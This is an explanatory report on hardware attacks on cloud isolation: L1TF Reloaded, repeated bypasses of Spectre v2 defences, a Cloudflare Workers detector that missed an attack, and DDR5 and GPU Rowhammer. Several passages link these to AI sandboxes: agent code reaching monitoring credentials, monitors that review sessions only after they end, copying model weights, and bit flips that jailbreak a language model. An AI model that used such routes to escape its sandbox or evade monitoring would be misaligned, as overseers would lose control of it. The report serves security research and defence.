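L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also called Foreshadow, is a flaw in Intel processors that became public in August 2018, seven months after Meltdown. It let a hostile virtual machine read data belonging to its host and to other guests. Cloud companies blocked the known attacks but left the root cause in place on older processors, because removing it would have used too much computing power. In 2025 VUSec used the same flaw to steal an encryption key from a virtual machine on Google Cloud.

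### What a guest could read

The researchers who found Foreshadow, an attack that stole data from SGX enclaves, reported it to Intel on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown and Spectre became public. Intel then investigated and found that the same flaw also let ordinary programs read the kernel's data, and let a hostile virtual machine read data belonging to the host and other guests (Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues, *Foreshadow-NG*, 2018).

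Every memory address a guest uses goes through two translations. The guest's operating system controls the first, and the hypervisor controls the second, which confines the guest to its share of physical memory. On affected processors, speculative execution could skip the second translation, so the guest could target any location in the machine's memory and recover the data stored there if a copy was in the L1 cache inside each core.

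A guest could read data that the hypervisor or another guest had left in the L1 data cache when it last ran on the same core. With simultaneous multithreading, it could also read data that another thread on the core was using at that moment.

Page-table isolation, the main repair for Meltdown, did not help against L1TF because the flaw did not depend on the attacker's memory map. Weisse and colleagues concluded that hiding secrets from that map had become necessary but was no longer sufficient.

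They called these the first attacks that "fully escape the virtual machine sandbox". Horn's earlier guest-to-host attack had to mislead one particular version of the host's code, but L1TF did not require misleading the host's code at all. *Meltdown strikes back* (Corbet, 2018) described L1TF as relatively easy to exploit for anyone who could choose a guest's operating system, as most cloud customers can.

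Corbet also pointed out that L1TF complicates the usual ranking of virtual machines as safer than containers. Virtual machines rely on extra machinery in the processor, which can have flaws of its own. Meltdown had exposed containers more than full virtual machines, but L1TF exposed virtual machines more, and companies that ran only containers directly on their servers had little to fix.

### Why providers did not remove the root cause

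A small change to the kernel stopped ordinary programs from exploiting the flaw, with almost no overhead. A hostile guest was harder to stop because it runs its own kernel and can leave that change out. Intel corrected the flaw in later processors, but no microcode update could remove it from the ones already in use, so companies with large fleets of these had to choose among software defences.

| Defence on an affected processor | Other guests' data | Host's data | Cost |
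|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the cache when it might hold secrets, and let only one customer use a core at a time | Protected | Exposed | Usually small |
| Clear the cache before every return to a guest, and pause the rest of the core whenever the hypervisor runs | Protected | Protected | Large |
| Clear the cache before every return to a guest, and switch off multithreading | Protected | Protected | Often up to 30% of speed, and half the virtual processors |
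| Have the hypervisor manage each guest's memory map itself | Protected | Protected | Large |

The software company Red Hat measured some of these performance losses in *Performance considerations for L1 Terminal Fault*. Clearing the cache selectively made no measurable difference to most programs and reduced the performance of a few by 3 to 4%. Clearing it every time reduced performance by up to 14% in one test of heavy file use. Switching off multithreading usually reduced performance by 0 to 30%, and the loss was small on machines that were less than half busy. But it also halved the number of virtual processors a cloud company could sell on each server.

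Cloud companies therefore focused on core scheduling, which keeps multithreading on but prevents customers who don't trust each other from running on the same core at the same time. According to Phoronix's *Core Scheduling Looks Like It Will Be Ready For Linux 5.14*, nearly all the large providers worked on it. Core scheduling and selective clearing together stopped one guest from reading another's data directly.

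One gap remained when a guest and the hypervisor ran on the two halves of the same core, because the guest could read whatever the hypervisor brought into the cache. Closing the gap meant pausing the guest whenever the hypervisor ran on the other half. Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling* calls it "debatable" whether anyone could exploit the gap in practice, and whether a defence would be worth the lost speed. There was some reason for doubt, since a hypervisor normally handles little that an attacker would want.

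Linux did not turn on the complete defences by default either. *L1TF*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives several reasons, including that switching off multithreading automatically could break existing systems. The document leaves cloud administrators to analyse their own risk.

Google and Amazon gave their customers a simpler message. On 14 August 2018, Google announced on its *Product Status* page that the infrastructure separating customers on its rental service was "protected against known attacks". Two days later, Amazon's cloud division announced in AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) that it had updated all the hosts of EC2, its own rental service. Google's wording was accurate, and protection against known attacks is all that a spot mitigation provides.

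### Testing the defences on real clouds

By 2025 nobody had reported a realistic attack of this kind on a commercial cloud, and many engineers doubted that one was possible. The known attacks were slow and error-prone, and researchers had mostly shown them on machines they controlled. In *Rain* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested whether such an attack would work on Google's and Amazon's production systems.

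The team rented virtual machines through ordinary customer accounts. It placed them on dedicated hosts, which run only one customer's machines, so that no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies gave permission and knew in advance which machines the team would attack and when. They also confirmed that dedicated hosts use the same hardware and software as shared ones. They told the team nothing else about their hypervisors or defences, so the team had to work these out from inside a guest.

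The team attacked another of its own virtual machines, which was running a common web server with default settings. It aimed to steal the server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the website. The attack started with no information about which other guests were on the host or what they were running, and had to find the key in more than 800 gigabytes of memory.

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in 14.2 hours on average. The team then filled a host with virtual machines that kept its memory, disks and network extremely busy, because many people expected such noise to defeat the attack on a real cloud. All ten attempts under this load succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average.

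The attack read about one byte per second, roughly half a million times slower than Meltdown's top speed. At that rate, about half the bytes were wrong on Google's machines, compared with about 5% on Amazon's. Google told the team that its own unpublished defence caused the extra errors. The defence slowed the attack but didn't stop it, because the team could check results during the attack and repeat any reading that made no sense.

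Preparation took most of the 14 hours, and reading the key took less than half an hour. The longest stage of preparation varied from half an hour to three days, so deleting a virtual machine after a few minutes would make this attack much harder. However, cloud customers often keep virtual machines for months.

The study doesn't show that an attacker could steal from a chosen company. To do that on a shared host, the attacker would first have to get onto the same server as the company, though someone willing to steal from any customer could skip this step. In either case, the server would need an old enough processor. No major provider publishes which processors it runs, so Hertogh and colleagues checked the machine types available to rent. Affected processors could be in use in 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel chips, and 4 of Google's 20.

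### Two flaws that seemed harmless alone

The team combined L1TF with a speculative out-of-bounds load, in which a program briefly reads beyond the data it is supposed to use and the processor then discards the work. A full Spectre attack also needs a second step in the victim's code that reveals the result. Code with only the load is called half-Spectre, and it is very common because programs constantly look things up in lists.

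Developers had examined each flaw and judged it harmless. Half-Spectre gave an attacker no way to see the data. L1TF could reveal data in the cache, but the defences kept other customers' secrets out of it. Each judgement was reasonable as long as the other flaw was absent, but both companies' older machines had both flaws. Hertogh and colleagues' main conclusion is that mitigating flaws one at a time, without removing their causes, leaves systems open to attacks that combine them.

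Engineers had already described in 2019 how the two flaws might work together against Xen, another hypervisor, and one of them showed it on Linux after adding suitable code to the kernel himself. Google later tried to remove all the half-Spectre code it could find from KVM, the Linux hypervisor that both companies base their own on. Within a few hours of reading the source, the VUSec team found a usable piece that Google had missed.

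Linux, Google and Amazon all adopted a small patch that removed that piece of code. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) do not consider this a lasting solution. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, which they sent to the companies, they wrote that removing such code "provides zero security guarantees". Programmers keep adding more of it, no tool can find it all, and experts do not agree on what counts.

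Checking every combination of flaws would be a large task. Someone who has judged 20 flaws separately still has 190 pairs to consider, before counting groups of three. Most pairs would be useless to an attacker, but finding the useful ones takes expert time that few companies have spent on flaws they consider closed.

### Why the attack failed to reach Amazon's guests

The same attack also got past the L1TF defences on Amazon's machines. It read data from the host and revealed that the two victim machines were there, but it could not read anything inside them. Amazon had removed guests' memory from the hypervisor's memory map, and speculative execution in the hypervisor can only load what is in that map.

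A hypervisor can work this way because it seldom needs to read its guests' data. The Linux kernel usually maps all physical memory, so an attacker can use any flaw that misdirects the kernel to read everything. Hillenbrand (2019), an Amazon engineer, called this shared map "a liability" when processors leak data, and proposed hiding guests' secrets from most of the kernel in *Process-local memory allocations for hiding KVM secrets*. The proposal, quoted in a reply by Christopherson (2019) of Intel, warned that L1TF could still leak arbitrary data if an attacker found the right code to load it.

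Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* guidance also warns that speculative execution may reload data after the cache has been cleared, and advises keeping secrets mapped for as little time as possible.

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of guarding even against classes of problems that "do not have known practical exploitation techniques". Because of this defence in depth, Amazon did not need to foresee the 2025 attack. The second layer of protection worked after the first had failed.

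Amazon's public statement went slightly further than the evidence. Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that guest data on Amazon's current system was "not at risk" from the team's attack, L1TF Reloaded. The team agreed that its attack had not reached any guest data. But Amazon would not say exactly which memory it removes from the hypervisor's map, and the team did not check whether guest data might remain in other places, such as the buffers that carry network and disk traffic. During testing, the team failed to find Amazon's records about a victim machine in one part of the map, then found them in another. The disclosure report urged Amazon to publish the details because its customers' security depends on them.

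This defence cannot hide the hypervisor's own code and records, because the hypervisor needs them in its map. Hertogh and colleagues argue that reading them could help an attacker exploit an ordinary software bug in the hypervisor, and such a bug might give the attacker control of the whole machine.

### Google's address-space isolation

Google responded by deploying address-space isolation on its affected processors. Under this design, the hypervisor normally runs with a restricted memory map that leaves out sensitive data, and switches to the full map only when it needs something the restricted one lacks. Slow defences, such as clearing the cache, are then necessary only around those switches.

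Google's engineers had been developing this design for years before the 2025 attack, but Google put it on these machines only afterwards. *Address Space Isolation*, by Weisse, Shahid and colleagues, presented it as an alternative to existing defences that either slowed machines down or gave incomplete protection. Weisse had earlier led the *Foreshadow-NG* report. Two Oracle developers, Chartre and Wilk, described a similar project after MDS became public.

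Someone still has to decide which data is sensitive, and any secret they miss stays in the restricted map. According to the disclosure report, there is also a risk while the hypervisor is using the full map. Xia, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) proposed a stricter "Secret-Free" hypervisor, which gives every part of the system a minimal view of memory that contains no secrets.

These designs change the choice that providers appeared to face in 2018. Complete protection against L1TF slowed machines a great deal, so accepting a small, theoretical gap was defensible. Removing guests' memory from the hypervisor's map slows them only a little, according to Hertogh and colleagues, and it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. But it takes a great deal of engineering, which is hard to justify while the existing patches seem to work.

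### Disclosure and the undetected tests

The team notified Google and Amazon in May 2025 and later told Intel, the Linux maintainers and other cloud providers. It made the attack public on 11 August at WHY2025, a hacker conference in the Netherlands. The three-month embargo was much shorter than the one for Downfall, partly because the fix needed only software changes.

Google paid the team $151,515. Paganini (2025), in *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations*, quotes the company as saying that this was the highest tier of its cloud reward programme and the first award at that level. Both companies had also given the team free access to their clouds for the research. The team praised the companies' openness and argued that providers with closed policies put customers at more risk. The support may have influenced that praise, although the team's findings were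 unflattering to Google.

The attacks ran on and off for several months, and both companies told the team that their monitoring had never detected them. A system Google had been running since 2018 to detect certain kinds of L1TF attack also missed them.

According to the WHY2025 conference page for *Spectre in the real world* (2025), these flaws matter little to most people, since an attacker who can already run programs on someone's computer has easier options. Cloud providers are different because their business is running strangers' programs. An AI developer does the same when it runs an agent's code. But the developer can record the programs an agent writes and the commands it gives, whereas a cloud company doesn't normally inspect its customers' work. To catch an attack like this one, the developer would have to recognise it in those records, because the machine may show no sign of it.

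## Repeated repairs of Spectre defences, 2018 to 2026

Intel corrected L1TF in later processors, but no chip maker has removed the cause of Spectre, because processors still guess where a program will go next. Since 2018, chip makers and operating-system developers have tried to stop one program from influencing the guesses a processor makes for another. Researchers have kept finding gaps in these defences, and most gaps have led to another repair.

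Most of the repairs concern Spectre v2, a variant that attacks indirect branches. These are jumps whose destination a program looks up while running. The processor guesses the destination from a record of earlier jumps, and an attacker can put misleading entries in that record to steer the kernel's speculative execution.

*TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) gives a history of the defences. Most either erase the attacker's entries before the kernel can use them or keep different programs' entries apart.

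### Retpoline and its successors

Retpoline, which dates from 2018, avoids using the record of destinations. It replaces each indirect jump with a return, the instruction that normally ends a subroutine and sends the program back to the code that called it. Processors guess the destinations of returns from a separate short list, the return stack. Retpoline puts a harmless entry at the top of that list just before each return, so the processor guesses a wrong but safe destination. AMD at first recommended delaying each indirect jump instead, but it adopted retpoline too after researchers showed that the delay was insufficient.

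Retpoline relied on processors always predicting returns from the return stack. Retbleed showed in 2022 that this could fail: on Intel processors the stack could run out of entries, and on AMD processors a return could pick up a misleading entry from the ordinary record of destinations. The Intel repair counted subroutine calls and refilled the stack when it ran out. The AMD repair sent every return in the kernel through a single location and cleaned the predictor's entry for that location each time a program called the kernel.

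AMD assumed that cleaning this one entry was enough. In 2023 an attack named Inception got around the repair, because AMD processors sometimes predict a branch where the program has none. These phantom branches could fill the return stack with false destinations while the kernel was running. AMD then introduced Safe RET, which puts a harmless entry on that stack immediately before every return in the kernel. Safe RET resembles retpoline, from five years earlier, but adds steps to keep phantom branches out.

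### Separating predictions in hardware

Meanwhile, Intel and AMD were building the separation into their processors. The hardware stops ordinary programs' entries from steering the kernel's guesses. The operating system had to trigger early versions of the protection at each switch into the kernel, but later versions work automatically.

This hardware separated the stored destinations, but processors also use a record of recently executed branches to choose among them. Branch history injection, published in 2022, showed that a program could still influence the kernel's guesses through this record. Many engineers thought an attack was feasible only if ordinary users could supply small programs for the kernel to run, using the Linux feature that Horn had used in 2018. Administrators could turn that feature off for ordinary users. *InSpectre Gadget*, a later study, demonstrated the attack without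 adding any code to the kernel.

In response, Intel recommended that operating systems clear the branch history whenever a program enters the kernel. Newer Intel processors can separate the history in hardware, and the latest do so automatically.

All these repairs were based on the assumption that misleading entries had to come from outside the kernel. In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* showed that an attacker could instead make the kernel's own branches interfere with one another. The paper describes the attack as defeating this kind of isolation "even when implemented perfectly". The attack read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes per second, more than eight times as fast as Horn's attack on the kernel in 2018. Intel recommended clearing the history in more places and introduced an instruction that acts as a barrier between old and new history.

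A second attack, Branch Privilege Injection, became public the next day. Its cause was closer to an ordinary engineering mistake. Intel's processors update their predictors with a delay, so a program could still train the kernel's predictions despite the hardware separation. A news item quoted in the AnandTech forum thread *Massive security hole in CPU's incoming?* reported that Intel had prepared a microcode update.

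### VMScape

A server that runs virtual machines must keep at least four kinds of software apart: the host's kernel, the host's ordinary programs, the guest's kernel and the guest's ordinary programs. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that exploits incomplete separation among them. According to their abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing hardware had dealt with the most obvious case of a guest controlling predictions in the host.

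The gap was between the guest and the part of the hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program on the host. On many Linux servers this program is QEMU, which simulates devices such as disks. The predictor did not fully separate QEMU from the guest, so a hostile guest could steer QEMU's speculative execution and read its memory.

The attack read 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the researchers extracted disk encryption keys in about 18 minutes. Reading a typical key at that speed takes only a second or two, so most of the time was presumably spent preparing the attack and finding the key.

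Linux Journal's *VMScape* quotes the researchers' claim that theirs was the first complete Spectre attack from guest to host "without requiring host code modifications and in default configuration". That claim needs some qualification, since Horn read a host kernel's memory from a guest in 2018, before the defences existed. VMScape, however, worked against a hypervisor with more than seven years of repairs in place.

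The researchers reported that the flaw affected AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and Intel's Coffee Lake. Linux kernel documentation also lists processors from the Chinese company Hygon and Intel's Cascade Lake, Alder Lake and newer generations. Linux developers list a processor when they think it needs the fix, even if no one has demonstrated the attack on it. Intel's Ice Lake is not vulnerable, although it is older than Alder Lake, which is listed, because the operating system already clears Ice Lake's branch history in software.

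The same documentation warns that a hypervisor with no secrets of its own can still be useful to an attacker. A program inside a guest might use the hypervisor to read the memory of that guest's kernel, which the program isn't allowed to access. This matters for an AI sandbox if the developer keeps monitoring software or credentials in the guest's kernel and expects the agent's programs not to reach them.

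Linux now flushes the branch predictor after a guest has run and before the hypervisor's user-space program runs again. It skips the flush when the host kernel can handle a guest's request itself and return straight to the guest, as it often can. This keeps the overhead to about 1% in typical use, according to Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*. Linux kernel developers chose this method because it works on every affected processor, and they left room for faster versions on particular models.

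The developers had labelled the patches for release by 4 September 2025. On 11 September Intel responded in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing mitigations could deal with the problem and that its engineers were working with Linux to apply them. Processors had indeed offered the flush for years, but nobody had arranged for Linux to use it at this boundary.

The VMScape fix also depends on the processor flushing its predictions correctly. In October 2024, grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* described an attack that worked because faulty microcode on some recent Intel processors left certain predictions in place after a flush. A host with that microcode would not get the full benefit of the fix, even with Linux up to date.

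### Interrupt injection and Branch Target Reuse

Safe RET and most of the other defences leave a gap, which may be only a few instructions long, between cleaning the predictor and using it. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan showed that attackers can exploit this gap, which the designers had assumed was safe. A processor often pauses its work to handle an interrupt, such as a timer going off, and ordinary programs can set timers. MIT News explains that the code that handles the interrupt can contaminate the predictor again if it runs during the gap.

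Trujillo and Yan used this interrupt injection to read kernel memory on an AMD Zen 2 machine with all default defences on. The attack read 5.47 bytes per second, and about 92% of the data was correct. In five of ten attempts, it found the file that holds the administrator's scrambled password, which took 18 minutes.

The researchers had told AMD and Intel in February. AMD engineers wrote a Linux patch dated 2 June, and on 6 August the company published a bulletin that listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. But The Hacker News (2026) found that the bulletin named neither the patch nor the Linux version that contained it. An administrator would have to know the patch's title to check whether a machine had it.

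Intel paid the researchers a bonus but decided no new mitigation was necessary. In its announcement, *TONTOU* (2026), Intel said that earlier guidance already covered this kind of behaviour and that it had not observed a complete attack on its processors. The Hacker News read that guidance and found no mention of interrupts. Arm also pointed to existing guidance and said the technique would not give an attacker direct control over a prediction on its designs.

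Intel was right that nobody had shown a complete attack on its chips. Trujillo and Yan had caused wrong guesses in the kernel on two Intel machines, but an attacker would also need suitable kernel code to reveal the data. Trujillo and Yan think such an attack is possible because other researchers have already found code of this kind. There is reason to take that view seriously, since engineers had called branch history injection infeasible before it was demonstrated.

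A month later VUSec published *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), another attack on Spectre v2 defences. Web browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel contain just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions while it runs. These compilers often put new instructions in memory that held old ones. The paper showed that the processor may keep its predictions about the old instructions and apply them to the new ones, so that it starts running the new code at the wrong point and skips a safety check.

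VUSec attacked the Linux kernel's compiler for small filter programs, which many sandboxes use to restrict system calls. The flaw was therefore in a component that people install to make containment stronger. The attack read memory at 8 bytes per second on a modern Intel processor. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that it worked on a default installation of Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, and recovered the administrator's scrambled password in three to five minutes.

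VUSec estimated that an attack on Firefox could leak tens of bytes per second, but did not build the full attack. It also tested GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, whose strict sandbox includes protection against Spectre. The attack could in principle get past that protection, but GraalVM's own activity wiped the predictions before VUSec could use them.

The hardware makers replied that processors already had a way to flush the predictor and that software should use it. Linux developers made the kernel flush the predictor on all cores when it reuses memory for a new filter program, and Oracle deployed its own mitigation. As with VMScape, the processor makers provided the flush and left software developers to find every place that needed it.

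### Cloudflare's test of its own service

Cloudflare uses much weaker hardware isolation in Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on servers around the world. Tens of thousands of customers can share a single process. The JavaScript engine, V8, keeps their data apart by restricting what each program can refer to. A program can start quickly because it doesn't need its own process or virtual machine.

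Spectre is dangerous in such a design because all customers' data is in one address space. Browser makers responded by moving different websites into separate processes. Cloudflare kept the shared process, removed accurate clocks and tried to make attacks too slow to be worthwhile. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) repeats an earlier warning that there is "no known complete defense against Spectre", whether a company separates customers by process, container or virtual machine.

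The 2021 work included an attack that leaked 120 bits per hour and a detector designed to stop it. The detector used processor counters to look for signs of an attack, such as an unusually high number of mispredicted branches, and moved any suspicious program into its own process. Most customers' programs could therefore keep sharing a process, and only the suspicious ones added the overhead of a separate process.

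Cloudflare tested this again in 2024 and early 2025, and published the results in August 2026. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that their new attack leaked up to 12 bits per second from the live service, 360 times the earlier rate, with about 99% accuracy. At that rate, reading a 32-byte key would take about 21 seconds, compared with more than two hours in 2021. The team stole a login token from another Worker it had set up as the victim, and did not access any customer's data.

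The team measured these speeds under favourable conditions. They ran the experiments at night on lightly loaded machines, kept attacker and victim on a chosen machine, and had help from Cloudflare's engineers for one of the tests. An outsider would have had a harder time, and heavier traffic slowed the attack. But Schwarzl and Pedersen write in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that getting the attacker and victim into the same process was easy and that the attack remained feasible on busy machines.

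The detector missed the attack for two reasons. First, it moved a suspicious program only after the program's current run had finished. The designers had assumed that a single run, normally limited to 30 seconds of processor time, was too short for an attack to steal anything useful, but in practice a run could continue for many hours. Second, the detector measured wrong guesses relative to a program's other activity, and the attack involved so much network traffic that the ratio looked normal.

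Schwarzl and Pedersen describe the problem as a limitation in how Cloudflare had implemented the detector, but in the paper Schwarzl and colleagues call both weaknesses fundamental to this kind of detection. That seems too strong for the first weakness, since a detector can check programs while they run. The second is harder to fix because attackers can add as much harmless activity as they like, and the operator must avoid flagging ordinary customers who do the same. An AI developer who monitors an agent's sandbox has both problems, particularly if the monitoring system reviews a session only after it ends.

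Cloudflare improved the detector's handling of long runs and heavy network use, but no longer relies on it alone. In September 2025, Cloudflare began using memory protection keys, a processor feature that lets a program access only the regions of memory marked with the key it holds, even when programs share a process.

Cloudflare has far more customers than keys. A processor has 15 keys, and V8 uses some of them, which leaves about 12. If Cloudflare assigned keys at random, a program would have a 1 in 12 chance of sharing its victim's key, so the keys would block about 92% of attempts to read another customer's data. Cloudflare therefore combined the keys with the V8 Sandbox, which replaces most full memory addresses with short offsets that can only reach a limited region. Cloudflare arranged these regions so that no two within 32 gigabytes of each other have the same key.

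The sandbox stopped the attack the team had built. But some parts of V8 still use full addresses, and Schwarzl and colleagues warn that other Spectre variants might work. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years, but its detector had missed the company's own test.

### How far the defences failed

Security researchers often describe this history as one of failure. *CCX* (2026), a proposal for running protected programs on Arm processors, states that most modern hardware countermeasures "have proven insufficient over time". That is a fair description of the predictor's history if a successful defence must close a flaw for good. Retpoline, the first hardware separation, AMD's response to Retbleed and Safe RET all needed further repairs.

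Most of the later attacks with a published speed were much slower than Horn's original one, so the need for repeated repairs does not mean the defences achieved little.

| Attack | What it got past | Tested on | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre on the kernel (2018) | No specific defence | Intel | About 2 kilobytes per second |
| Training Solo (2025) | Hardware separation | Recent Intel | Up to 17 kilobytes per second |
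| VMScape (2025) | Guest and host separation | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes per second |
| Interrupt injection (2026) | Safe RET | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second |
| Branch Target Reuse (2026) | Linux's default defences | Modern Intel | 8 bytes per second |
| Cloudflare Workers (2026) | Detection and restricted clocks | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 | Up to 1.5 bytes per second |

Training Solo is a clear exception, so attacks have not become steadily slower. Even where attacks are slow, the repairs protect large files much better than they protect passwords and keys. Copying 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about a century at VMScape's speed and more than two months at Training Solo's. But every attack in the table could copy a 32-byte key in less than half a minute once the attacker had found it.

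Some later attacks also worked on fewer machines. Trujillo and Yan tried interrupt injection on four processors and caused wrong guesses in the kernel in 0.75% of attempts on Zen 2, 0.22% on Intel's Arrow Lake and 0.037% on an older Intel server chip. They saw none on Zen 4, although AMD listed it as affected. AMD did not list Zen 5. New hardware therefore closes some gaps, but VMScape affected Zen 5 and several recent Intel generations.

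The repairs have made the defences complicated. *SpecIBT* (2026), which proposes a defence with a formal proof, points out that protection now depends on compilers, operating systems and processor features that are all hard to get right. It attributes many successful attacks to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions. The faulty flush on Intel chips was an implementation mistake, while the belief that interrupts were harmless was an optimistic assumption that more careful programming of Safe RET alone would not have corrected.

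The published record may make these defences look weaker than they are, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts to break them. It may also make them look stronger than they are, because governments or criminals may have found flaws and kept them secret.

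## Rowhammer: when one program can change another's memory

Rowhammer, the weakness in memory chips, lets a program change data it has no permission to write, whereas the attacks on processors only let one program read another's secrets. This failure of integrity can do more damage than a failure of secrecy because the program may gain control of the whole machine.

### How reading one row changes another

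A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every cell at least once every 32 to 64 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. Opening one row repeatedly makes cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. The attacking program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so the processor's memory protection doesn't block it.

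Kim, Daly and colleagues first described the effect in 2014. *JENGA* (2026) explains that only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, so an attacker also has to get valuable data stored in one of them.

Newer chips are more vulnerable because their cells are smaller and closer together. In the DDR3 memory of 2014, flipping a bit took about 139,000 openings of a row between refreshes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites later measurements of about 10,000 for DDR4, the next generation, and 4,800 for a type of memory used in phones.

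### From memory errors to control of a machine

Engineers first considered Rowhammer a reliability problem. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero used it to give an ordinary program kernel privileges. Such attacks often corrupt page tables, the kernel's records of which physical memory each program may use. The fixes for Meltdown and Spectre do not stop these attacks, because the processor is correctly enforcing a corrupted record.

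In *Flip Feng Shui* (2016), Razavi, Gras and colleagues used Rowhammer to attack one virtual machine from another. Some hosts save memory by keeping a single copy of data that several virtual machines have in common. The attack corrupted a shared copy to weaken the other machine's cryptography. Other researchers carried out Rowhammer attacks from JavaScript, on phones and over a network.

Rowhammer can also reveal secrets, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the values stored around it. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* concludes that cloud providers cannot isolate their customers securely without a defence against Rowhammer.

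### The defences in DDR4 and DDR5

Makers of DDR4 chips added a defence called target row refresh, which detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a small number of rows at once. In 2020 Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues showed in *TRRespass* that an attack could exceed this limit and flip bits. Two years later, an improved attack called Blacksmith produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4.

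DDR5 resisted attacks much better at first. Its chips have a more sophisticated version of the same defence, as well as error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the chip can repair small errors. By 2024 researchers had flipped bits on only one DDR5 device.

Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) studied how the new defence worked and found gaps in it. Their attack, *Phoenix*, first published in September 2025, flipped bits on all 15 of the DDR5 devices they tested. On a desktop computer with default settings, an ordinary program gained full administrator control in as little as 109 seconds. Kaspersky reports that the team also demonstrated the theft of a private encryption key.

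All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, which SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* describes as the largest DRAM manufacturer. The study therefore does not show how well other makers' DDR5 would resist the attack. The team also used only one type of AMD processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. The attack required detailed knowledge of SK Hynix's undocumented defence, and such defences differ between manufacturers and even between models.

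Keeping the design secret slowed researchers down, but once they understood it, they could attack every device in the test. Google says this is because these defences are probabilistic and not random enough, so an attacker who learns how they behave can avoid them.

### Bit flips in graphics memory

A separate graphics card has its own memory, which holds the weights of any AI model running on the card. *GPUHammer* was the first Rowhammer attack on such a card. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They tested only four of the card's many memory banks and found at least one weak cell in each.

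The team used the bit flips against five image-recognition models. A single flip reduced the accuracy of the best one from 80% to less than 0.5%. All five ended at about 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

One bit can do so much damage because the models stored each weight as a 16-bit number in which a few bits set the scale. Changing the highest of those bits from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, and one weight that large can dominate the calculation. Two of the four flips the team tried changed that bit. The other two changed less important bits and had almost no effect.

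The attack worked only if the attacker and victim took turns on the same card and ECC was switched off. The team found no bit flips on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on the RTX 3080. Nvidia can also divide a card so that different customers' data never shares a memory bank, which would block this attack.

Careful changes to a model could be harder to detect than damage that makes it suddenly fail at everything, which is easy to notice. Coalson, Woo and colleagues reported in *PrisonBreak* (2025) that at most 25 targeted bit flips can jailbreak a language model, making it ignore its safety training. This is much harder than ruining a model, because an attacker using Rowhammer would need weak memory cells in the right places.

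The Toronto team told Nvidia about the problem in January 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia advised customers in July to turn on ECC and said that the risk depended on the memory device, the system's design and its settings. Many systems leave ECC off by default on these cards. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. They considered this acceptable because ECC would have stopped their attack.

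### From the graphics card to the host

Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, became public in spring 2026. They corrupted the card's page tables and used the corrupted tables to reach the host computer's memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes Andrew Kwong, one of the researchers behind GDDRHammer, describing the result as "complete compromise of the machine".

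GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only on hosts with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, and it is off by default on many computers. GPUBreach took over the host even with the IOMMU on.

Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards the researchers tested were vulnerable, but cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory were not.

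According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, Google paid $600 for the report of GPUBreach and evidently did not think it very dangerous. It had paid $151,515 for the L1TF attack on its cloud the year before. ECC still stopped GPUBreach at the time, which may explain some of the difference.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, removed that reassurance in August. By using the card's memory system more efficiently, they produced far more flips than any earlier attack on a graphics card. Their comparison includes figures from all five attacks on the same model of card, the RTX A6000, with ECC off:

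| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined an AI model's accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Access to all the host's memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host, even with ECC on |

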